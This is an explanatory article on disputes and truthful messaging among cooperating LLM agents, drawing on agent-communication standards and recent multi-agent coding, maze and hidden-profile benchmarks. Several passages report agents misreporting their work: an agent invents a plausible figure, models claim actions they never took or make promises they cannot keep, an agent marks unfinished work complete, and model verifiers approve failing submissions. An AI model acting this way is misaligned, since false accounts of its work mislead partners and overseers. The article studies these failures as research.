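# Settling Disputes and Keeping Messages Truthful Among Cooperating AI Agents

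## What it means for AI agents to disagree and to tell each other the truth

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a database or a web search, reading the results and exchanging messages with people or other agents. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. Each sees only part of the work and relies on what the others report. Two agents can therefore reach contradictory conclusions, and an agent can act on a false report without being able to discover that it is false. Computer scientists studied both problems long before language models existed, in systems whose agents followed hand-written rules. Today's agents write to each other in ordinary prose, which makes the older solutions harder to apply.

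In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) sort multi-agent systems by who controls the flow of work. Under centralised control, a manager agent, called an orchestrator, splits the task among subagents and combines the results they report back. Under decentralised control, the agents deal with each other directly. Many systems mix the two. Agents with no authority over one another are called peers.

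Suppose a retailer wants a report on its third-quarter sales. The orchestrator asks a data agent to extract revenue from the sales database, an analyst agent to compute growth and look for causes, and a writing agent to turn the findings into prose. Each agent returns its results to the orchestrator. The analyst may also ask the data agent directly whether the figures include refunds. The agents exchange mostly text and files. Details of the work, such as the query the data agent ran, the error it met on the first attempt and the rows it discarded, remain in that agent's own context (the text available to the model) unless somebody arranges to forward them.

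A message reaches the receiving model as more text in its prompt. Bădică and colleagues contrast this with the expert systems of the 1980s, where "telling" the system a fact wrote it into an explicit store that a developer could inspect and correct. A language model has no such store, and it uses the new fact for the current session without changing its weights. A developer therefore can't look up whether the analyst agent has accepted the data agent's figure, and can only look for clues in its later output.

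### Four kinds of dispute

A dispute is a conflict between agents over a fact, a goal, a resource, how their parts fit together, or whether a piece of work is valid.

The data agent reports revenue of $4.2 million, but the analyst finds $4.6 million in a finance department summary. This is a dispute over a fact, so it has a correct answer, called the ground truth. Experimenters usually know the ground truth when they test such systems, but agents in real use usually don't.

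Disputes over whether the agents' work fits together are harder to notice. Suppose the data agent groups sales by calendar quarter, while the analyst compares them with a budget whose quarters start a month later. Each agent's part is correct on its own, but the chart that combines them is wrong. Neither agent has stated anything false for the other to object to.

Sometimes agents have conflicting instructions or need the same resource. The orchestrator may have told the writing agent to keep to two pages and the analyst to make sure that every caveat appears, or two agents may need a database connection that serves one query at a time. Somebody with authority then has to set a priority, because more facts about sales won't resolve a conflict over goals or resources.

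In a dispute over validity, agents disagree about whether the work supports its conclusion. For example, a reviewing agent might object that the analyst's growth estimate rests on a faulty seasonal adjustment. Finding the same number in a ledger would not settle the dispute, because the estimate could be right even if the adjustment is faulty.

One kind of disagreement can look like another. The clash between 4.2 and 4.6 million, for example, may arise only because one figure is net of refunds. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, trace conflicts to differences in interpretation and values as well as in knowledge and goals. In one of their examples, driving agents may respond differently to an alert to "slow down due to road conditions". They add that agents can reach contradictory conclusions from identical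 information, and that imperfect agreement can hide a conflict and lead to confident, unreliable decisions. Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, but the calendar example shows how easily a conflict could stay hidden, so silence among agents is weak evidence that they agree.

A settlement is the point at which a system acts on one side of a dispute, whether or not that side is right. Many ways of reaching a settlement have little to do with which side is right. The orchestrator might adopt 4.2 million because that figure arrived first, or because the data agent expressed more confidence. Hu and colleagues point out that in planning tasks, the outcome can depend on which agent proposes first, even from the same starting conditions. Asking more agents doesn't help if they all read the same dashboard and it counts refunded orders as sales, because they will agree on the same wrong figure.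 Correlated errors like these, which different agents make on the same questions more often than chance would produce, limit what any vote can achieve.

Even outside evidence can settle a dispute wrongly. A verifier, meaning a program or agent that checks a claim against something other than the sender's word, might confirm that a figure matches a database that is missing data for a region. A settlement that might be wrong still has some value, since agents that keep arguing can't deliver a report. But how often a method ends disputes is a separate measurement from how often it ends them correctly. When agents disagree about priorities, a settlement can be judged correct only relative to what the people who set the task wanted.

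### Truthful, honest and complete messages

A message is truthful if its content matches the world, and honest if it matches what its sender has reason to believe. Suppose the overnight import of sales from the northern region failed without raising an error. The data agent runs the right query and reports the result, 4.2 million. Its message is honest but false, because the missing sales make the total too low. Suppose instead that the query timed out and the agent made up a plausible figure, 4.6 million, which happens to be correct. That message is truthful but dishonest, and a receiver who later checked it against the ledger would trust an agent that had invented the number.

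"Has reason to believe" refers here to the evidence the sender has received in tool results and messages. This meaning doesn't depend on whether a language model believes anything at all, a question Bădică and colleagues describe as still under discussion. An observer with the data agent's logs could judge the message's honesty by comparing it with the query results. The observer would find the invented figure this way, but might well see no sign of the failed import.

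A message can be true and honest and still mislead. The analyst reports that revenue grew 12 per cent over the previous quarter, which is true and supported by its evidence, but leaves out that a single bulk order in the last week of September accounts for the whole increase. The writing agent then concludes that demand is rising. A complete message would have included any information the sender had that would change what the receiver does. This standard is hard to meet because the sender has to judge what matters to a receiver whose job it may know only in outline. If it forwards everything to be safe, the receiver has to sort through all of it on top of doing its own work.

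### Why the receiver often cannot check

The simplest obstacle is that one agent may have evidence the other cannot see. If only the data agent has credentials for the database, the analyst has nothing to compare the figure with. The analyst also cannot see the data agent's actions, so when the data agent writes that it has reconciled the totals with the ledger, the analyst receives only that statement and no record of the work.

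Even when an agent has the access it needs to check another's work, checking can take too much work. An analyst that reran every query would repeat the data agent's job, which would defeat the purpose of dividing the task. An agent may also lack the skill to check. The writing agent could read the analyst's whole calculation and still be unable to tell a sound seasonal adjustment from a faulty one, and this difficulty grows when a weaker model receives work from a stronger one. Some checks also take longer than the decision allows. If the report is due at nine and the reconciliation runs until noon, the orchestrator has to act on another agent's claim before it can be verified.

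Removing one obstacle may not help with another. For example, giving the analyst a read-only login solves the problem of private evidence, but the writing agent still cannot judge the statistics.

### The sincerity condition and its critics

In the 1990s, designers of agent systems tried to make honesty a rule of the language agents used. They drew on speech-act theory, developed by the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, which treats an utterance as an action such as informing, requesting or promising. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) gave each message a label, called a performative, that declared which action the sender was performing. Labrou and Finin, in *Towards a standard for an Agent Communication Language*, gave the performative "tell" the precondition that the sender must believe the content.

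The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, carried the idea into a standard. FIPA (2002) lists 22 communicative acts with conditions in formal logic. For an agent *i* to "inform" an agent *j* of a proposition φ, the following must hold:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The first part means that *i* believes φ. The rest means that *i* does not already believe that *j* has a view on φ, whether a firm belief for or against it (Bif) or only a leaning (Uif). The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe φ too. FIPA calls a sender that meets the first part "sincere".

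This requires only honesty, so the data agent with the failed import satisfies it, and so does the analyst that leaves out the bulk order. FIPA left the receiver to decide whether to adopt the belief, based on how much it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. In a footnote, FIPA acknowledged that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but placed such cases outside the specification's scope.

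Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge both objected in 1998 that no observer can check a belief. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) restated the objection as the problem of testing whether a program that supposedly follows a standard respects the standard's meaning whenever it communicates. Testing "inform" requires establishing that the program believes its own message, and nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to programs. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, give the example of old software inside a wrapper that lets it exchange FIPA messages. The wrapper can label any output "inform", but no definition fixes when the old software believes something, so an inspector cannot check whether the label is correct. Labrou and Finin had themselves remarked that designers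 could adhere to such formal definitions simply by declaring that they complied.

One solution was to define belief, or knowledge, by the state of the program. In Wooldridge's definition, a program knows φ if φ holds in every state of the whole system that the program cannot tell apart from the present one, meaning every state in which its memory and place in the code are the same. "Inform" then becomes a property an engineer can try to prove. Vieira and colleagues did something similar for AgentSpeak, a programming language whose agents keep an explicit list of beliefs, but acknowledged that their result holds formally only for AgentSpeak agents. Both solutions require looking inside the agent, which is awkward when different companies own the agents.

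Singh proposed defining messages by the commitments between agents rather than by the agents' beliefs. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), a later work in the same tradition, illustrates this with a sale. A seller's offer creates a commitment. When the buyer accepts, the buyer is committed to paying the price and the seller to supplying the goods, even if one or both of them privately didn't mean what they said.

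*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment by six elements: a debtor, a creditor, a triggering condition, an action, terms of release and a window of time. If the data agent promises the analyst corrected figures within an hour of the import finishing, anyone with the message record, the import log and a clock can tell whether it kept its promise. A factual report could also carry a commitment, such as to produce the underlying query on request. Others could then check whether the sender kept that commitment, but the report could still be false. The data agent could hand over its query at once and the total would still omit the northern region. Checking commitments also requires a record that others can see, which is often missing when, for example, two coding agents make each other promises about work in progress.

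### Agents without a list of beliefs

Language models reopen this argument because they use neither performatives nor explicit beliefs. Bădică and colleagues compare an older buying agent, which would send a shop agent a structured message labelled "request", with a present-day one that writes "Find out how much item 66A costs!" The receiving model has to infer what kind of act this is. Agents gain flexibility because they no longer need a vocabulary fixed in advance, but a measured result, a guess and a promise can now look much alike. Current protocols do little to prevent this confusion. According to *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), A2A and MCP, standards that connect agents to one another and to tools, fix the format of a message but do not check that both sides understand its content the same way.

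Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) extend the older objection in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, a paper for the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. Classical agents had explicit beliefs and intentions, or at least mathematically defined rules, so engineers could verify their dialogues. In a language model, all of this is implicit in the network, and a verifier has no explicit belief or commitment to examine. An agent that has followed a protocol so far may depart from it on the next turn.

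Nieves and colleagues propose verifying an agent's dialogue instead of its internal workings. A verification agent questions the language-model agent, or watches it talk to a person, and translates each assertion into a logical rule. It combines these rules with the rules of the dialogue and a list of required properties, then checks for a contradiction. If the agent asserts that *p* leads to *q* and later that *q* leads to *r*, but the specification forbids *r* from following from *p*, verification fails. The paper proposes this method but reports no experiment, and it names the translation of noisy text into logic as an open challenge. The test also catches inconsistency more readily than falsehood. A data agent that kept repeating an incorrect figure of 4.2 million would pass unless the specification included the correct one.

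Tang and colleagues measured how language models handle commitments, though to users rather than to other agents. They call a promise empty when the agent's tools and runtime give it no way to carry the promise out, as when a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it promises a reminder for tomorrow. A detector model picks out the promises, and fixed rules compare each one with the agent's configuration, so the check requires no assumptions about what the model believes. With no tools and no information about the runtime, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of responses to 293 requests, either by making empty promises or by reporting actions they had not taken. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model that also served as the study's judge, failed in 4.4 per cent.

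Better models did not fully solve the problem. Every model sometimes promised an action but never made the necessary tool call, even when a suitable tool was available. The checker can catch that omission, but it checks only whether the right tool was called, not whether the details match the promise, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

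## Two coding agents on one codebase: conflicts nobody notices and promises nobody can check

A checker that can read an agent's tool calls can at least find promised actions that never happened, but two agents writing code on separate machines cannot check each other this way. Each has its own copy of the program and knows about its partner's copy only from messages, so a mismatch between their parts may stay hidden until somebody combines them. Software is useful for studying such disputes because a test suite can then show whether the combined program works, regardless of what either agent claimed.

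*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), an early catalogue of such failures, sorts those found in runs from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 modes under three headings: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result. Misalignment includes withholding information a partner needs, ignoring what a partner wrote, and failing to ask when an instruction is unclear. In one case of weak verification, an agent approved a chess program after checking that it compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. Designers had fixed much of the agents' roles and workflow in these frameworks, so it is hard to separate the agents' failings from the designers'. Later experiments removed most of that structure.

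### Two features, two machines, one merge

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of agents 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, both agents start from the same state of a library and each adds a different feature, seeing only the description of its own. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and for every group of features the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests. But in 77.3 per cent of tasks the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore their partners will often write conflicting code.

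Each agent works in its own container, a sealed environment with a private copy of the code. It can send its partner a free-text message at any time, which appears in the partner's prompt at the next step. Both agents are instructed to announce exact files and line ranges, avoid overlapping edits and finish with a status report. When both have stopped, the evaluation merges their patches (sets of changes) with Git, the standard tool for tracking and combining versions of code. A small model resolves trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

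For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent. GPT-5 completed 48 per cent of tasks alone and 28 per cent in a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47 to 26 per cent, MiniMax-M2 from 36 to 14 and Qwen3-Coder from 22 to 13. The weakest model, a general-purpose Qwen3, had little room to fall and went from 6 to 5 per cent. The gap between working alone and in a pair was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four.

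In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues also split closely related work between two isolated human developers. These pairs solved about nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for agents, so the arrangement alone doesn't explain the agents' failures. Coding skill doesn't explain them either. On tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models still failed about half the time as a pair.

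### Agreeing where to edit without agreeing what to build

The agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages. Messages reduced textual conflicts, but Khatua and colleagues found no significant effect on success. Under an ordinary Git merge, messaging raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent, but once the evaluation's clean-up steps had resolved simple conflicts, the rate was 27.9 per cent with or without messages. Much of the messaging therefore prevented conflicts that automatic merging could have resolved anyway.

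In one failed run, two agents extended Outlines, a Python library for controlling the output of language models. The first agent added a registry of filters just above a class named Prompt. It reported that the registry was in place and that Prompt still had its "dataclass" label, which tells Python to write the class's constructor automatically. Meanwhile, the second agent had removed that label and rewritten Prompt as an ordinary class with its own constructor. It told the first agent that the merge should combine their changes cleanly.

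Git compares text, and it found no conflicts because the agents' edits didn't overlap. But the second agent's rewrite had overwritten the region that held the registry, and the merged module lacked both functions. When the tests tried to import register_filter, the import failed. The first agent's report was true of its own copy, and the second agent had openly described its rewrite, but each had assumed that the other's version of the file would survive alongside its own. Importing one function from the merged program would have exposed the problem immediately, but neither agent had one to test.

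Another pair worked on Jinja2, which fills templates with data. One of its filters groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option to treat upper and lower case as different, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words in total, nearly all about files and line numbers. The case option was supposed to be off by default, so that "CA" and "ca" fall into one group. The second agent added both options to its own patch, hoping to prevent a conflict, and reported that the case option was on by default. Its partner never objected. This conflict resembles the one between the data agent and the analyst, who used different calendars, except that here one agent stated the incompatible value in a message.

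### How the pairs failed

To count such failures, the researchers read failed runs to build a list of symptoms, then had GPT-5 label the rest. Human experts agreed with its label in 48 of 50 sampled cases. The rubric counted a run as a coordination failure only if the conversation contained evidence of one, so the shares below exclude runs that failed only because an agent wrote faulty code.

| Symptom | What happened | Share of coordination failures |
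|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | Both agents built the same thing and overwrote details | 33.2% |
| Divergent architecture | Design decisions were incompatible, even under a clean merge | 29.7% |
| Repetition | Status messages added little new information | 14.7% |
| Unresponsiveness | A direct question or request got no answer | 8.7% |
| Unverifiable claims | An agent reported a change without evidence its partner could check | 4.3% |
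| Broken commitment | An agent claimed to have finished work that was missing | 3.7% |
| Dependency access | Nobody warned of a clash between imports | 1.7% |
| Placeholder misuse | An agent applied an agreed insertion point differently | 1.5% |
| Parameter flow | An agent built on an outdated interface | 1.3% |
| Timing dependency | Agents agreed on an order that the merged code did not keep | 1.1% |

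Work overlap and divergent architecture make up 63 per cent of the total. Both can occur while the agents answer each other promptly and politely. Neither fits easily into Cemri's misalignment category, because most of the failure modes there describe faults in the conversation.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs to judge why coordination failed. In 42 per cent, one agent clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise or made one that nobody could check, and in 26 per cent, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. These are human interpretations of a small sample, so the ranking is less certain than the fact that all three problems occur.

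### Three missing abilities

Khatua and colleagues conclude from these runs that current models lack reliable ways to represent what a partner has actually changed, commitments that can be checked after the merge, and how separate changes will interact.

An agent can receive its partner's messages and still fail to account for the partner's work. In one run, an agent announced that its code would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner stated exactly where it would put the supporting code. The first agent then edited the file as though that code would never arrive. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training may teach models to distrust claims they cannot verify. This distrust is sensible when users try to mislead a model but unhelpful when the model cannot see its partner's work.

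Promises failed because the agents had no shared record against which to check a public commitment of the kind Singh describes. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104, to run before anything else in a function. It later announced, with a tick mark, that the work was complete, but the merged code contained no such check. The researchers recommend pasting the function's signature (its name, parameters and default values) or the changed lines into the message. The receiver could then build against the pasted text, although the sender could still paste code that it never saved.

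The third ability concerns code that works on each agent's side but fails when merged. In one task, an agent renamed a function from edit_file to edit_files and made it accept a list of files. Its partner kept building on the old version, which inserted a single file name into a command. After the merge, the list reached code that expected one name, and the program tried to open a file whose name was the text of the whole list. To avoid this, an agent has to work out what every caller of a changed function will now receive, including callers its partner is still writing.

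Some pairs did better without prompting. In one, an agent said it would edit lines 68 to 84 of a file, and its partner replied that it would insert its code only after line 84. In another, an agent proposed two complete ways to divide the work and asked its partner to pick one. Such exchanges were rare and appeared mostly in successful runs. They were specific, but agreeing on line ranges only prevents agents from editing the same lines. The Jinja2 pair had agreed on line ranges too. An agreed interface would also have specified the function's parameter names, defaults and return value.

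### Giving someone the job of combining the work

Pairs of agents still complete fewer tasks than single agents, but the gap has shrunk with later models. With GPT-5.5, a single agent completed 56 per cent of tasks and two peers sharing a Git repository completed 51 per cent, according to CooperBench (2026), the benchmark team's results page from May. The agent software had also changed, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement.

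When the agents could access each other's code, they failed in a new way. In 32 per cent of the peer runs, the two final patches were identical, because the agents had each pulled in the other's work and both ended up with the solution for one feature and lost the other. Identical patches can't conflict, so anyone judging by merge conflicts would have counted these runs as successes.

The researchers then made one agent the lead and gave the pair a shared task list and scratchpad. Each agent still built one feature, but the lead also collected the other's patch, combined the two and reran the tests. This arrangement passed 61 per cent of tasks with a formal protocol for updating the task list and 62 per cent without one. Merge conflicts were more common than in the peer arrangement, occurring in 79 per cent of pairs against 56 per cent, but more tasks passed because the lead had to resolve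 them. On a subset of about 50 tasks, removing the scratchpad cut the number of passes from 31 to 15. The lead also became a single point of failure. It worked for about two minutes after its partner had finished, and in 87 per cent of the full team's failures the combined patch was so broken that no test could run.

Whether a team helps depends partly on how well one agent does alone. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives each role its own sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points from working in a team, while the stronger Opus 4.7 gained 2.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4. Dividing a task adds both planning and chances for error, and an agent that already plans well has less to gain from the extra planning.

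*Relic* (2026) tests an alternative that keeps the agents equal. Agents that repeatedly run into coordination problems can propose a rule, which the software enforces once the group adopts it. For a joint coding task, both agents must review the work, repeat the integration and confirm that they are submitting the same merged version. On 47 tasks from Khatua's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 26 alone, 13 as two ordinary peers and 28 as two peers using the rule system. The rule system removed the penalty for cooperating, but a lead of two tasks over the single agent is too small to show that a pair is better.

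In a longer project from the same study, the agents adopted a rule for interface changes after repeated failures where components met. Anyone changing a public interface had to check it against the written contract and attach current test results before the change could be approved. Software enforced this rule 211 times across 12 proposed changes. Inherited rules helped new agents more when software enforced them. New agents passed 25.4 per cent of behavioural tests with no inherited rules, 34.6 per cent with the rules as text and 41.2 per cent when software also enforced them. The size of the gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.6 points.

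### Few conflicts can mean little cooperation

Agents can also avoid integration problems by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine and shared a forum and a code repository with the others. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. Some swarms were told only in general terms to form teams, some were assigned roles, and some had one agent as chief executive, but the choice among these prompts made little difference.

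The researchers measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end, and how far agents worked on the same files. For one agent and one file, code sharing is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent's overall score averages this over its files, giving more weight to files in which it wrote a larger proportion. If *p* is the fraction of a file that the agent wrote, the score is

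Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

with both sums running over the agent's files. Suppose an agent wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another. Its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.18. An agent that shares no file scores zero, and one that makes small additions to many files owned by others scores close to one. The study reports the score of the median agent.

Merging became harder as the swarms grew, especially for the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. Their agents worked on the same files and often made conflicting proposals, which they then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but the median agent kept very high ownership of every file it touched. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high fraction of its proposals while sharing files relatively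 often, though sharing was low in absolute terms for every model.

Opus 4.8's agents had mostly stopped working on anything together, yet they would rank far above Opus 4.6's as cooperators if we only counted conflicts. Separate files are often good engineering, and a swarm hunting for independent bugs loses little by using them. In a game, however, the combat code and the inventory code must use compatible definitions of a sword, whoever owns the files. Neither of Anthropic's measures tests that. Every swarm produced a poor game, with inscrutable controls and a pace unsuited to human players, so a high merged fraction did not guarantee that the parts worked together.

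Agents running the same model may also conflict because they make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together created a branch named "mvp-game-loop". A similar tendency could help explain why duplicated work was the most common symptom among the coding pairs, which also ran identical models.

### What agents disagree about in a maze

Code makes it hard to tell a disagreement about facts from one about design. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler task. Two agents must find a route through a six-by-six maze. Each has a map with half the cells hidden, but together the maps show every cell. The agents must agree on each move before taking it, but they may describe the maze however they like. A third model extracts the agreed route from the conversation, and a program compares it with the real maze.

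Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when one agent received both maps. In one case, two Grok 3 agents settled a dispute wrongly because one wrote coordinates as row then column and the other as column then row. The start and goal, (1,1) and (5,5), read the same in either order, so the mismatch didn't show. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), the first applied the report to the wrong cell. It gave up its own correct view of that cell, reasoning that a wall on either map must block the way, which is a sound rule when both agents mean the same cell. They then agreed to move down, into the actual wall.

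The researchers annotated disagreements in a balanced sample of conversations. Factual disagreements were about what a cell contained or whether a move was legal. Non-factual ones were about strategy or grounding, meaning how the agents should refer to places and moves. The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event depend on several factors, to compare weak, medium and strong models, and to compare identical pairs with mixed ones.

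Weak models disagreed least. Medium models had the most factual disagreements, and strong models had significantly more disputes over strategy and grounding than medium ones. The odds of any disagreement were 0.60 times as high for identical pairs as for mixed pairs. If mixed pairs disagreed in half their runs, for example, identical pairs would disagree in about 38 per cent of theirs. But when a disagreement arose, it was about as likely to concern strategy or grounding in identical pairs as in mixed pairs of comparable strength.

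The low rate among weak models is hardly a sign of success, since they also solved fewer mazes, and two agents that never compare their maps have little to disagree about. The shift among stronger models also affects how a system can settle disputes. Checking the right map settles a dispute over a cell, but not one over which route to explore. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a cell a wall, then corrected itself when Grok 3 Mini pointed out that Gemini's earlier description showed a path there.

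Settling conventions at the start helped a great deal. OpenAI's o3 typically opened by listing the maze cells it could see, naming the corner it counted from and asking about particular hidden cells. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker agents that did the rest of the work. o3 helped less the later it joined the weaker agents' conversation. An agreed coordinate system plays the same role in a maze as an agreed function signature in code, and it is easiest to settle before anyone has built on a different assumption.

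### Checking moves, checking code and checking the tests

Two agents can agree on an illegal move, as the Grok pair did. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave two agents different parts of the information needed to solve a tabletop puzzle. When they added a verifier that checks moves against the rules of the game, one model's success rate rose from 51 to 80 per cent. Such a verifier settles disputes over legality regardless of which agent sounds more confident, and it can reject a move that both agents favour. It needs access to the state of the game and rules that a program can apply. It can't settle disputes over strategy, because a legal move can still lead away from the goal.

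Replacing the program with another language model loses much of this protection. In *TeamBench*, model verifiers approved 49 per cent of the submissions that failed a fixed grading script. A model reviewing work can repeat the error that Cemri and colleagues observed with the chess program, accepting code that looks finished without checking that it does what it should.

A shared test suite run on the combined program is the closest thing code has to a rule-checker. It would have caught the missing registry in Outlines and the list of file names passed to the wrong command. The agents in Khatua's benchmark could not run one because the researchers withheld the tests until the end. Before either agent starts, a team outside the benchmark could write tests for the points where the two parts meet, then run them after every merge. Either agent could then check a promise such as "the case option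 is off by default" by running the tests.

Tests can settle a dispute wrongly when the tests or the task specifications are mistaken or incomplete. The audit in *Relic* found problems with the specifications or tests in 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs. One task named a parameter "compress", but its test used "compression". Another specified JSON and CSV files, but its test also required YAML. A third required an error message, but its test accepted only one exact wording, which the task had never mentioned. In cases like these, an agent that followed its instructions would lose the dispute.

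The audit deserves some caution because the auditors were evaluating their own system and did the audit alongside their runs. Before exclusions, their rule-based peers passed 63.0 per cent of the tasks with a verdict, and the benchmark team's lead-and-member arrangement passed 63.5 per cent of the same ones. After all exclusions, the figures were 79.1 and 74.4 per cent. The two systems also ran on different models. Still, many of the faults are clear from the task descriptions, and 111 of the 183 pairs involve what the auditors class as definite defects rather than ambiguities.

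Code can also pass its tests while a real conflict remains. The audit found that the descriptions of two features in Pillow, an image library, contradict each other. One requires that saving an image to a new file preserve its read-only status, and the other requires that the default make the destination writable. Yet Khatua and colleagues had reported a joint solution that passed every test for each group of features. If both findings are right, the tests never check the behavior on which the descriptions conflict, and two agents could pass them all without meeting one of the requirements. Somebody with authority over the library would have to choose the default.

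## Evidence split among agents: the unshared fact and the lying source

The two agents in the maze could see which parts of their maps were blank, and a program could compare their route with the real maze. Agents that diagnose a fault or choose a supplier often have neither advantage. They may not know that a colleague holds a fact they lack, and they may have to act before their conclusion is tested. Such a group can fail because the only agent with a decisive fact doesn't share it, or because one source reports something false and the others believe it.

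### How four honest agents choose the wrong option

A hidden profile is a group task in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, while facts that only individual members know reveal the right one. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced such tasks in the 1980s to study human groups.

Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers of packing machines, Alder and Birch, and that every fact below deserves equal weight.

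| Fact | Favours | Known to |
|---|---|---|
| Alder charges less | Alder | All four agents |
| Alder delivers sooner | Alder | All four agents |
| Alder gives a longer guarantee | Alder | All four agents |
| Birch's machines break down less often | Birch | All four agents |
| Birch's machines use less power | Birch | Agent 1 only |
| Birch keeps spare parts nearby | Birch | Agent 2 only |
| Birch trains staff for free | Birch | Agent 3 only |
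| Birch buys back old machines | Birch | Agent 4 only |

Each agent knows three facts for Alder and two for Birch, so all four start out preferring Alder. But the full list has five facts for Birch and three for Alder.

Discussion may not correct this, because any of the four agents can mention a shared fact but only one can mention a given private fact. If each agent has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a shared fact comes up 76 per cent of the time and a private one 30 per cent. After one private fact is mentioned, the agent that mentioned it still counts three facts for Alder and two for Birch, while the others count three for each. All four prefer Birch only once three private facts have been mentioned, which happens in about 8 per cent of such discussions. Nobody has lied or miscounted, and the agents may take their early agreement as a sign that they are right.

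Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four Claude agents, which chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. Over 400 episodes per model, most agents in a Mythos 5 group chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time. For the other models, the figure was between 17 and 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents voting at random would reach a correct majority in 31 per cent of episodes, since a two-two tie is not a majority. Most of the models therefore gained little or nothing from talking.

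Facts in real tasks are rarely equally important, and an agent may not recognise that its own fact matters. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a group choosing where to evacuate. Everyone knows that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. North Hill, which still has a driveway, is the right choice. But the river level seems harmless to an agent that hasn't heard about the dam.

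Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 65 such tasks and ran 15 models on it. Groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the information. On three of the tasks, human groups with split facts chose correctly 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people given every fact. Most of the benchmark's tasks were selected because GPT-4.1 agents with partial information nearly always failed them. The results therefore show how groups handle hidden profiles, not how often such cases arise in ordinary work.

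Longer discussions did little to help groups of GPT-4.1 agents, which were right 23.3 per cent of the time after 15 rounds and 13.3 per cent after 20. Instructing the agents to share everything raised accuracy to 46.7 per cent. But when the researchers appended all of each agent's facts to its first message, on a set of 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models could use the facts once they had them, so most of the failure came from agents not sharing them.

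A milder change achieved much of the same gain, even though the agents were not told that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7 per cent.

### What a message has to carry

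Posting every fact is practical when each agent holds a handful, but not when one holds a database. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three ways a group can then lose information it has. The message format may be unable to carry the information, the sender may leave out the fact that matters, or the receiver may get the fact and misuse it. They tested each on small artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answer.

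The most compact format is a single probability, which is sometimes enough. In one task, a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. A reading of "faulty" multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If all three sensors read "faulty", the odds become (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93 per cent. Each agent alone would report 70 per cent. Averaging the three reports would also give 70 per cent, which is too low because independent pieces of evidence strengthen each other.

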